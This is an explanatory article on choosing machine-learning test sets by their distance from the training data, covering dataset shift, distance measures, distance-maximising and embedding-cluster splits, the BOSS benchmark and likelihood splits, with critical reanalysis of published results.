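# Test sets chosen for their distance from the training data: methods, uses and pitfalls

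## What it means for a test set to lie far from the training data

Researchers judge a machine-learning model by its answers on a test set, a collection of inputs with known correct answers that were not used in training. The most common way to make a test set is a random split, which divides one dataset by chance into a training part and a test part. For many datasets, the makers or early users published a fixed division, called the standard split, so that different groups can compare their scores. In both cases, the test items usually have the same source and collectors as the training items, while the inputs that people later give the model come from somewhere else.

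A model can score much lower on new data than on a random split. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) trained a small classifier on top of the language model BERT to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped in sentences from a corpus of books. On random splits, the classifier made 80% fewer errors than guessing would. They also tested it on a new sample, meaning test data collected separately from sources the model ought to handle, in this case other books from the Gutenberg corpus. There it made 45% fewer errors than guessing. If guessing gets half the items right, accuracy fell from about 90% to a little over 72%.

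The problem persists with newer language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports on classifiers that flag malicious prompts from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. One classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one with probability 0.997 when both came from datasets used in training, and 0.912 when both came from datasets left out of training. The rate of wrong rankings therefore rose from 3 to 88 in a thousand.

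Results like these are why researchers deliberately build test sets that differ from the training data. But to call such a set "far" from that data, they need to say what differs and have a way to measure how much.

### What can differ

Each example pairs an input x with its correct answer y. The training distribution gives the probability of each pair of x and y in the training data, and the test distribution does the same for the test data. A random split leaves the two distributions equal, apart from chance differences. Data from a different distribution than the training data is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, recommend the term "dataset shift" for any difference between the training and test distributions and sort the main cases by which part of the distribution changes.

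- Covariate shift changes which inputs occur, P(x), while the correct answer to each input, P(y | x), stays the same. The example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* is a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
- Label shift changes how common each answer is, P(y), while the inputs that go with each answer, P(x | y), stay the same. A disease becomes more widespread, for instance, but its symptoms do not change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift.
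- Concept shift changes the correct answer itself: P(y | x) moves while P(x) stays put. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink.

Researchers do not always use these names consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a shift in which P(y | x) stays fixed, and another that defined it as one in which P(y | x) changes.

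The usual measures of distance use only the inputs, so they miss any change in how those inputs should be labelled. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme case in which the labels for cats and dogs are swapped while the pictures stay the same. The distance between training and test inputs is then zero, but a model that learned the original labels gets every picture wrong. Anyone who builds a test set by distance is therefore assuming covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule for labelling them does not.

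The assumption that the rule linking inputs to answers stayed the same becomes hard to check when the test set is very far from the training data. Under covariate shift, statisticians can normally correct for the difference by giving more weight to training items that are more common in the test data. If a test input had no chance of occurring in training, the required weight is infinite and the correction fails. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift also becomes ill-defined when training and test inputs do not overlap. The training data has no P(y | x) for an x that never occurs in it, so there is nothing to compare the test answers with. People then have to use their own judgment about the task to decide whether the rule stayed the same.

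### Three things called "adversarial"

Much of the work on difficult test sets uses the word "adversarial", and it has at least three meanings.

The oldest sense of "adversarial example" concerns small perturbations. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes inputs altered slightly, in the worst possible direction, so that a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly identifies a picture of a panda but misidentifies a copy that looks identical to the human eye. The attacker keeps the numerical difference between the two pictures very small, so the altered copy is about as close to ordinary data as an input that causes an error can be. The term has since been used more loosely. In *Defense Against the Dark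 Arts* (2018), Goodfellow, who coined it, acknowledges that the field has no standard definition and prefers a broader one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the model makes one.

In other work, an adversarial test set consists of items that a particular model gets wrong, which need not be altered. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, started with ordinary photographs of the kinds of objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and deleted those that the image classifier ResNet-50 recognised. They then chose clear pictures by hand from the rest to make a test set called ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 was the adversary model, the model whose errors or representations determine which items enter the test set. This is a form of adversarial filtering, which removes items that are easy for a chosen model. *The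 Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) discusses a related method in which paid writers invent examples, with a model answering in real time, until they find ones on which it fails.

The formal version of this second meaning doesn't involve distance. *SWAG* (2018), which introduced a dataset for commonsense inference, defines a dataset as adversarial for a model if the model has a high expected error when trained on all items but one and tested on the one left out, averaged over all items. The training and test items come from the same distribution, so a dataset can meet this definition without being out-of-distribution.

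"Adversarial" also describes ways of dividing a dataset. Søgaard and colleagues call a split adversarial when the test part differs as much as possible from the training part. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) follows this usage in a study of software that cuts words into their meaningful pieces. It compares random splits with splits that maximise the distance between the pieces in training and those in testing, which are chosen without using any model's mistakes. *Task Discovery* (2022) instead uses "adversarial split" for a division that researchers pick to fool a network, which belongs with the test sets built from a model's errors. "Distance-maximising split" is therefore a safer name for the kind Søgaard and colleagues describe.

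There is a large literature on small perturbations, mostly about attack and defence. Test items chosen because a model fails on them, and splits that maximise the distance between training and test data, address a different problem, that of unaltered inputs the training data did not prepare the model for.

### From one item to another

The simplest way to compare two texts is by word overlap. "The cat chased the mouse" and "the cat chased the dog" contain five different words between them and share three, an overlap of 0.6. The measure takes little compute and is easy to inspect. *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (2022) applies it to whole test sets, to check that distance-maximising splits had picked different words from random splits. But word overlap ignores meaning. Compared with "the cat chased the mouse", "the mouse chased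 the cat" has an overlap of 1, while "a feline pursued a rodent" has an overlap of 0.

Researchers usually measure the distance between inputs by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an input, and networks tend to give similar lists to inputs with similar content. The most common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared images this way, using embeddings from CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. They found that the scores matched how similar the images looked in both style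 and content.

A single number for style and content together loses information, because either can change without the other. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish images that differ from the training data in style but not content, such as a cartoon of a familiar animal, from images that look the same but have different content, such as a Tyrannosaurus when the training classes include only Triceratops. They also point out that the set of possible OOD inputs is infinite, and that researchers speak of "near" and "far" OOD data without a model-independent measure of nearness. Measuring distance in an embedding does not solve this problem, because another network would produce different distances.

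### From an item to a set, and between two sets

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measure how far a test item lies from the training set by its nearest-neighbour similarity, which is the highest similarity between that item and any training item. Averaging this value over all the test items gives a figure for the whole test set.

The Wasserstein distance compares two sets as wholes. Picture each as a pile of earth of the same total weight, and consider every plan for reshaping one pile into the other. The distance is the average distance the earth travels under the cheapest plan. For points on a line the cheapest plan is easy to find. Jang, Won and colleagues (2025), in *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples*, give the formula for two sets of equal size n. Sort both, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on upwards, and average the gaps:

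W = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 can be split evenly into training and test sets in several ways. If the training set is 1, 3 and 11 and the test set is 2, 10 and 12, pairing the items in sorted order gives gaps of 1, 7 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance is their mean, 3. Each test item is 1 away from its nearest training item, so the mean nearest-neighbour distance is 1. If the training set is instead 1, 2 and 3 and the test set is 10, 11 and 12, all three gaps are 9, so the Wasserstein distance is also 9. The nearest training item to each test item is 3, at distances of 7, 8 and 9, so the mean nearest-neighbour distance is 8.

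| Training | Test | Wasserstein distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 11 | 2, 10, 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 1, 10, 11 | 2, 3, 12 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 1, 2, 11 | 3, 10, 12 | 3.67 | 1 |

Between the top two rows, one measure triples and the other grows eightfold. Between the bottom two, one rises and the other falls. The measures differ because the Wasserstein distance matches each training item only once, so it depends on how many items lie in each region. In the top row, the low numbers include two training items but only one test item, so the extra training item has to be matched with a test item across the gap. Nearest-neighbour distance ignores such imbalances because any number of test items can share one neighbour. A test set can therefore have a sizeable Wasserstein distance from the training data even when every test item has a close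 match there.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the items of one set 0 and those of the other 1, shuffle them, train a classifier on part of the mixture and score it on the rest. If the sets are equally large and come from the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50%. With a thousand items to score, it would seldom differ from that by more than about three points by chance. Søgaard and colleagues tried a similar check on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of news text. A simple classifier using only frequent words distinguished the corpus's development section from its test section with 64% accuracy, and from their new sample with 69%. By this measure, the new sample was only slightly further from the development section than the test section was.

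However, separability cannot increase once the two sets can be told apart without error. A threshold of 6 already separates 1, 2 and 3 from 10, 11 and 12 perfectly, so moving the test items to 100, 101 and 102 cannot improve the separation, but it raises the Wasserstein distance from 9 to 99. Jang and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulation. As they moved one set of points away from another, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a common measure of how two distributions differ, levelled off, while the Wasserstein distance continued to reflect the shift.

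For images, researchers often use the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of embeddings. Hendrycks and colleagues measured a distance of about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between either of them and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A, which they had assembled from a model's errors, was therefore also distant. For data made of discrete parts, one measure is the Chernoff coefficient, which compares how often each part or combination occurs in two sets.

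### What researchers dispute

Greater distance from the training data doesn't necessarily make a test harder. Domain adaptation theory gives an upper limit on test error that rises with distance, but the actual error can be well below that limit, so distant items can still be easy.

A second dispute is about validity and fairness. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* argues that if a model makes any mistakes, someone can assemble a test set on which it scores zero, so an absolute score on such a set is meaningless as a measure of capability. It treats using these sets to rank models against one another as a largely separate matter. The selection may also favour items with wrong or debatable answers.

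Søgaard and colleagues wanted to estimate how well a model will do on the next batch of real data, and a deliberately extreme split might make that estimate too high or too low. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) accepts that random splits can overestimate performance but concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

A fourth question is whether anyone can still measure the distance when a model is trained on much of the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that sketches with no close counterpart in ImageNet's training images had near matches, and sometimes exact duplicates, in LAION-400M, a web collection of some 400 million captioned images. When a company keeps its training data private, outsiders cannot check for such matches. For models with private training data, *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text,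 infers that data is out-of-distribution when the models perform worse on it. This is practical, but without an independent measure of distance, one cannot tell whether distance caused the drop.

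## Choosing test data by its distance from the training data

The case for splitting a dataset by distance came out of an argument about part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Since 2002, researchers had compared English taggers on one standard split of Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, worried that years of competition on the same test sentences had rewarded taggers that happened to suit those sentences. They ran six taggers dating from 2000 to 2018 and, on the standard split, reproduced the ranking from the original papers. They then retrained every tagger on each of twenty random splits of the sentences.

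Most of the ranking stayed the same. The clearest exception involved two taggers, Stanford and LAPOS. On the standard split, Stanford labelled 97.35% of tokens (words and punctuation marks) correctly and LAPOS 97.22%. The gap, about 170 tokens in a test set of nearly 130,000, was statistically significant. But Stanford was significantly better on only one of the twenty random splits, and it did worse on two. On a re-annotated version of much of the same text, it was never significantly better and did worse on fourteen of twenty splits. Gorman and Bedrick recommended repeating the comparison over many random splits to establish that a new system is the best. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later developed this idea into a method that uses repeated splits of several datasets to estimate how likely one model is to outperform another.

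Gorman and Bedrick also found slightly higher scores on the random splits. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling spreads the sentences of each article over both parts, so such imbalances become rare. This does little harm when comparing two taggers on equal terms, but it matters more when predicting how a tagger will do on next year's newspaper, because the tagger won't have been trained on sentences from those articles.

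### The case for distance

Søgaard and colleagues took up that second aim and found that random splits and new samples can rank systems differently. The last layer of their tagger chose the labels of a whole sentence jointly. Removing this layer lowered the tagger's score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on a new sample of news text from 0.927 to 0.930, a difference they report as significant.

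New data can differ from old data even when the source stays the same. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline-writing model on news from 1994 to 1998 and another on news from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on news from 2004. Both did better than copying the article's first sentence, but the older model's advantage was only about half as large as the newer one's. One cause was that "US" had largely replaced "U.S." in the meantime.

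When collecting and labelling new test data would take too much time or money, or there is nothing new to collect, the next best option is to split the existing dataset so that the test set differs from the training set as new data would. A distance-maximising split does this without new labels. It does not depend on the mistakes of any particular model, and nobody has to guess in advance which property of the data will change. Another argument for it is that, if new data is only a different mixture of the kinds of items already in the dataset, the most distant split should be close to the worst case, so a model that does well on it should also do well on the new data.

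### How the algorithm picks a test set

Finding the split with the greatest distance is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently for every dataset. With only 100 items, there are already about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 of them for testing. Søgaard and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

1. Store all the items in a ball tree, an index that groups nearby items into nested balls so that a search can skip whole groups. The distance between two items is their Wasserstein distance.
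2. Pick a random point as the centre of the test set.
3. Put the k items nearest to that point into the test set.
4. Train and tune the model on everything else, then score it on the test set.
5. Repeat with new centres, five times in all, and average the scores.

The procedure cuts one compact region out of the data without checking whether another split would be more distant. How far that region lies from the rest depends on where the centre happened to fall. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 again, with three items for testing. A centre at 11 picks out 10, 11 and 12, which gives the greatest possible Wasserstein distance, 9. A centre at 7 picks out 3, 10 and 11, which gives only 3.67. Søgaard and colleagues also average over their five regions instead of keeping the worst one. "Compact held-out regions" would therefore be a more accurate name than theirs, "worst-case splits".

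To measure the distance between two items, the splytters library, which reimplements the method, treats each item's list of numbers as a one-dimensional distribution, according to its *API reference*. Computing a Wasserstein distance then begins by sorting both lists, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) are at distance zero. If the numbers are word counts, sorting discards which word each count belongs to. "The cat chased a mouse" and "my uncle sells old boats" each contain five different words once, so the distance between them is also zero. Used this way, the measure mostly reflects how long a text is and how often it repeats words. Embeddings don't rely on word counts, but sorting still mixes up their dimensions. The library also offers splits that cluster a model's internal representations, which use a different idea of distance.

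An independent trial suggests that the method makes tests harder, though unevenly. ljvmiranda921 (2022), in *Your train-test split may be doing you a disservice*, applied it to named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Compared with the standard split, the F-score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are right, fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for Wikipedia text, from 0.46 to 0.31 for online discussions and from 0.86 to 0.85 for Reuters news. The new Reuters test set seemed to be full of sports scores, dates and sums of money, possibly because the search for neighbours used word counts, although the blogger admits to cherry-picking some of the examples.

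ljvmiranda921 also split the same datasets by a few arbitrarily chosen grammatical features, such as gender and number. Those scores were 0.73, 0.31 and 0.71, so a rough criterion chosen by hand made the test at least as hard in all three cases. The trial had no new samples, however, and cannot tell which of the splits gives the better estimate of performance on new data.

### Seven tasks, five kinds of test data

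Søgaard and colleagues had new samples for seven tasks. One was part-of-speech tagging, and two were "probing" tasks, in which a simple classifier predicts facts about a sentence from BERT's embedding of it. The other four were writing headlines, estimating how much editing a machine translation needs, predicting emojis in tweets and sorting news headlines by topic. Each new sample came from a source similar to the training data's: another news agency, other books, the next day's tweets, or the same news sources at a later date.

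Most of the scores are error reductions over a baseline:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's score and p_b is the baseline's. The baseline is random guessing, except for headlines, where it copies the input sentence. If guessing gets half the answers right and the system gets 90% right, r is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. An r of zero means the system does no better than the baseline, and a negative r means it does worse. For translation quality, the figures are root-mean-square errors instead, so lower is better.

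| Task | Standard split | Random split | Longest sentences | Distance-maximising split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probing: word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Probing: swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
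| Emoji prediction | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks, most of all on the swapped words. Distance-maximising splits overestimated it on four tasks and underestimated it on three. On the swapped words they gave 0.706, much closer to the random-split estimate than to the true value.

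Søgaard and colleagues compared the methods by the mean squared difference, across tasks, between each split's score and the score on new samples. This error was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for splits by sentence length and 0.011 for distance-maximising splits (0.013 if calculated from the rounded scores in the table). By this measure, distance-maximising splits had less than half the error of random splits, and they required no new labels.

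However, the result depends heavily on the two probing tasks, which share a source corpus, a language model and a type of classifier. They account for about 96% of the advantage of distance-maximising over random splits. Recomputed from the other five tasks, the mean squared error is roughly 0.005 for random splits, 0.009 for sentence length and 0.004 for distance-maximising splits. Most of the remaining advantage comes from translation quality, whose errors are in a different unit and arguably do not belong in the same average. Without that task as well, random splits have the lower error, at about 0.002 against 0.005 for distance-maximising splits. This is mainly because of emoji prediction, where the model did worse than guessing on the distance-maximising split but somewhat better than guessing on the next day's tweets.

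There is no good reason to exclude the probing tasks permanently, because random splits gave their most misleading estimates on them, and a method that avoids large errors is useful even if it gains nothing elsewhere. The method also looks better when tasks are counted instead of errors averaged, since the distance-maximising split came closer to the new sample than the random split did on five of the seven tasks. But a result at least that good would occur by chance 23% of the time. Seven tasks are too few to establish that distance-maximising splits predict performance on new data better than random ones. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* later compared the two on 19 languages.

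Søgaard and colleagues also conclude that their results invalidate the covariate shift assumption. They reason that if new data were only a reweighting of the old, the worst split should be at least as hard as the new sample, but on four tasks it was easier. However, their algorithm does not find the worst split, and a more distant or harder split might have matched the new samples. For part-of-speech tagging, they also mention that differences between annotators could explain the drop. In that case the labelling had changed, and no choice of inputs would have reproduced the drop.

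They would prefer future benchmarks to include several independent test sets, which would also let researchers check whether a difference between systems holds across datasets. They offer distance-maximising splits as a fallback for people who can't get such sets. Suvanto gives a more recent reason to want new data. In *Part-of-speech taggers’ performance reduces on novel data sets*, taggers with reported accuracies of around 97% did worse on a new test set, although its makers had designed that set to be challenging. Where items carry dates, a chronological split, which tests on the most recent items, is easier to get than new data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* lists such splits among the safeguards that researchers have suggested.

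### Splitting by sentence length

The simplest way to make the test set differ from the training data is to sort the data by one property. Søgaard and colleagues put roughly the longest 10% of sentences into the test set, so that every test sentence was longer than any in training. On five of the seven tasks, this split still gave a more optimistic estimate of performance than the new samples did. For emoji prediction and news classification, the long texts were even easier than a random selection, perhaps because a longer text contains more clues to its topic or mood.

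Sentence length had a strong effect on the probing tasks. As a control, Søgaard and colleagues also picked sentence lengths at random and held out all sentences of those lengths. The scores, 0.554 for word classification and 0.798 for swapped words, were close to those on the standard split, so the difficulty came from sentences longer than any in training. Scores on a split that held out sentences with the rarest words were 0.339 and 0.731, between those for the standard split and those for the longest sentences.

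Everyone can see what a split like this tests. If a model fails on long sentences, its developers know what to work on, whereas a test set taken from a compact region in a space of word counts may have no obvious description. Søgaard and colleagues themselves recommend such biased splits, partly to learn which characteristics of the data affect performance. But someone has to choose the property, and it has to vary enough. In ljvmiranda921's trial, splitting by length raised the F-score on online discussions from 0.46 to 0.49, possibly because the long and short texts there did not differ much in length. *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* describes an attempt to split words by how many meaningful pieces they contain, but no threshold seemed to divide the words in the required proportion of three to two.

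### Choosing among whole datasets

Any split of a single dataset is limited to that dataset's sources and annotators. To avoid this limit without labelling new data, researchers can train on one existing dataset and test on others that different people made for the same task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier researchers had mostly picked these datasets for their popularity. In sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, a common pair was IMDb and SST, which both consist of film reviews.

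Yuan and colleagues proposed BOSS, a benchmark with one training dataset and three test datasets for each of five tasks: sentiment analysis, named-entity recognition, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions by picking out a passage of text. Each training dataset had to be large and varied, so that a model could learn the task and not just the quirks of one source. The test datasets had to pass two checks.

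Yuan and colleagues first checked how similar the datasets were. They computed an embedding for every text with SimCSE, a model trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings in each dataset to get its centroid and took the cosine similarity between centroids, multiplied by 100. They discarded candidates that were too similar to the training data and kept at most one dataset per type of source. For the second check, difficulty, they trained a model on the training dataset, tested it on all the candidates and gave priority to those on which its performance dropped most.

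For sentiment analysis they trained T5-large, a mid-sized language model, on Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. On held-out Amazon reviews its accuracy was 90.9%. The other candidates came out as follows:

| Dataset | Source | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 | no |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to fool models | 57.3 | 47.4 | yes |
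| Yelp | Customer reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 | no |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 | no |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 | yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 | yes |

Similarity ruled out DSC, but performance decided most of the rest of the selection. IMDb and SST are almost equally far from Amazon, yet T5-large did better on IMDb than on Amazon itself and much worse on SST. IMDb has no neutral reviews, which may make it easier. DynaSent, which was built to be hard, is the hardest of the three chosen datasets even though it is the least distant. At least three other test datasets in BOSS also consist of items designed to make a model fail. A model with a low score on BOSS therefore struggles with these datasets, but the score can't establish that their distance from the training data is the reason.

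A centroid is also a crude summary of a dataset. Two datasets that cover different topics can have the same centroid, just as {1, 12} and {6, 7} have the same average. High similarity between centroids is therefore weak evidence that two datasets are alike, although low similarity is decent evidence that they differ.

Scores dropped sharply on BOSS. When models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 89.4% on the training dataset's own test items to 36.2% on ANLI, which people wrote to mislead models. Guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%. In question answering, the score fell from 93.1 to 37.5 on a set of quiz questions paired with web search results. Yuan and colleagues tried five existing methods for making models more robust, but only one, FreeLB, beat ordinary training on more than half of the datasets.

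They also varied the models' size, training time and amount of training data to see whether gains on the training dataset carried over to the others. For sentiment analysis and named-entity recognition, each point gained on the training dataset brought less than a point on the others, so the gap widened as models improved. On ANLI, accuracy first fell and then rose. On AdvCivil, a set of toxic and harmless comments altered by an automated attack, models did worse as they improved on the original comments. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to rely on superficial cues, which the attack removes.

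Across the tasks, smaller models trained on the full training dataset did better on that dataset, while larger language models without task-specific training did better on most of the others. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo, with a few Amazon reviews as examples in its prompt, scored 87.8% on Amazon, below T5-large's 90.9%. On DynaSent, it scored 77.2%, compared with 47.4% for T5-large.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the smaller models. The T5-large sentiment scores it uses also helped decide which datasets entered BOSS, so the test sets were chosen partly because T5-large did badly on them, and any other model had a good chance of looking better. The labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" also lose their meaning for a model that was not trained specifically on Amazon reviews. In toxicity detection, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 60.2% on the supposedly familiar comments and 80.6% on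 AdvCivil, the supposedly distant version. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which of their datasets are out-of-distribution for models trained on huge public text collections.

A later paper, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), compared 19 models after further training on particular tasks. On many pairs of training and test datasets for classification, the best model scored above 90% accuracy on the first dataset and about as well on the second. The paper suggests that such pairs may no longer be demanding enough for research on robustness. Other pairs still showed large gaps. T5-11B, a much larger relative of T5-large, scored 93.8 on the question-answering dataset SQuAD after training on it, but 65.4 on DROP, another reading-comprehension dataset. After training on questions about news articles, the same model scored 12 points higher on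 DROP than on the news questions.

BOSS has stayed in use. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes it as a notable effort to make such tests more challenging. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) uses its sentiment and toxicity datasets and states that it does not investigate what makes them hard. Researchers often skip measuring distance when they test newer language models. For example, *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that both of its benchmark datasets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests.

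## Splits based on what the model itself finds unfamiliar

*Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) uses the model's own embeddings to find unfamiliar inputs. A network trained for a task tends to give similar embeddings to inputs that share features relevant to that task, so holding out a whole region of the embedding space should leave some of those features scarce in training, even if nobody can name them. The split therefore depends on the model, whereas a split by sentence length holds out the same sentences for every model. This matters because people choose length on the grounds that long sentences are hard for people, but a model may cope with them and still fail on texts that look ordinary.

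### Holding out clusters of embeddings

Züfle and colleagues tried this on hate speech detection, where models often latch on to particular slurs or targets. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing general model further on labelled examples of the task. They used BERT-base, the smaller BERT-medium, RoBERTa, and HateBERT, a BERT with extra training on abusive Reddit posts.
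2. Take the embedding of each text from the model's final layer, in some versions compressed to 10, 50 or 200 numbers.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one and moves the centres until the groups settle.
4. Assign whole clusters to training or test, so that the test set holds 10% of the data and both parts have the same class proportions.
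5. Train models on the training part and score them on the test part.

The fourth step can be done in two ways. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT looks for any combination of clusters whose class counts add up to the required totals. If the test set needs 20 hateful and 80 harmless posts, a cluster with 5 hateful and 30 harmless posts can be combined with one that has 15 and 50. The clusters don't have to be near each other, so the test clusters may be scattered among the training data. CLOSEST-SPLIT starts with the cluster whose centre is farthest from the others, adds its nearest neighbours while they fit, and fills the remaining places with single items close to the test centres. Like the Wasserstein split, it holds out one connected region, but in a space shaped by the task.

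The rule about class proportions prevents a test set from being hard merely because its mix of classes is different. In the Reddit data, 23.5% of the comments are hateful. If the test set contained only hateful comments, a model that answered "not hateful" whenever the evidence was weak would score badly, even on comments much like those in training.

On random splits of the Reddit data, all four models had an F1 score of about 82% for the hateful class. On CLOSEST-SPLIT, the score was mostly between 0 and 25%. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT also lowered the scores, but by amounts that varied widely with the random starting point of the clustering. The second dataset, HateXplain, consists of posts from Twitter and Gab that annotators labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. The average F1 over these three classes was between 60 and 66% on random splits, and CLOSEST-SPLIT lowered it by about 36 points,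 to the level of guessing or below.

A score this low could mean that the training part no longer contained enough to learn the task. To check this, Züfle and colleagues had set aside a random 10% of the data beforehand. On these posts, models trained on the CLOSEST-SPLIT training part of HateXplain did about as well as models trained on a random part, so the CLOSEST-SPLIT models had learned to classify ordinary posts. The check is less informative about the held-out region, because only about a tenth of the set-aside posts should fall there, and even a complete failure on them would lower the model's score by only a few points.

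A split made from one model's embeddings was also hard for the other three, though each model did slightly worse on its own split. Researchers can therefore use one split to compare several models, at least when the models are as closely related as these four.

### Can people see what makes these splits hard?

Züfle and colleagues correlated the drop in F1 with properties of each split that people can observe:

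| Property | Reddit | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between training and test | 0.24 | −0.51* |
| Sentence length in the test set | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Rare words in the test set | 0.13 | 0.44* |
| Hate keywords under-represented in training | 0.47* | 0.32* |

The asterisks mark statistically significant correlations. Two further properties, measured only on HateXplain, were not significant: how many target communities were under-represented in training, and how the mix of Twitter and Gab posts differed. Missing keywords correlated with the drop on both datasets, as one would expect of models that rely on slurs, so Züfle and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that no surface property clearly explains the drop on both. But a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only 22% of the variation and one of 0.32 for 10%, so most of the difficulty remains unexplained.

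Another possible explanation is that the posts held out from HateXplain are borderline cases more than distant ones. In a plot of RoBERTa's embeddings, they occupied a mixed region between the normal and the hateful posts. Models trained on the split also scored about 5 points higher than usual on validation data, as they would if the hardest posts had moved to the test set.

The rule about class proportions may even favour such cases. Reif and Schwartz (2023) also cluster the embeddings of fine-tuned models in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, and they found that standard algorithms tend to produce clusters dominated by one class. A single region with all the classes in the right proportions is then most likely to lie where the classes meet. Embeddings from models without fine-tuning did not produce comparably hard splits of the Reddit data. This fits the explanation, because only fine-tuning arranges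 the texts by their labels.

Clustering may not be worth the trouble for people who only want a stable estimate of performance. *Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation* (2025) found that no clustering algorithm was consistently best. On datasets with unequal classes, random splits with matched class proportions gave less biased and less variable estimates than cluster-based splits, and took less computation.

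### Testing on improbable text

Embeddings show which inputs a model groups together, but the probability a language model assigns to a text is a more direct measure of how unusual the text is. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) train on the texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns the highest probability and test on those with the lowest. They argue that a system that handles language reliably must generalize from common utterances to rare ones, because no training set can contain all the rare ones.

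GPT-2 predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

s(x) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The items with the lowest scores form the test set. Every extra token lowers the score, so long texts tend to end up there. If each token has a probability of one in ten, a text of five tokens has a probability of one in 100,000 and a text of ten tokens one in ten billion. To control for this, Godbole and Jia first tried dividing the score by length, but that overcorrected and filled the test set with short texts. They then also made splits by grouping texts of equal length and taking the least probable share of each group.

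They used GPT-2 both with a simple prompt and after fine-tuning on the dataset. For the fine-tuned version, they divided the data into three parts and scored each part with a model fine-tuned on the other two, so that no text seemed familiar merely because GPT-2 had been fine-tuned on it.

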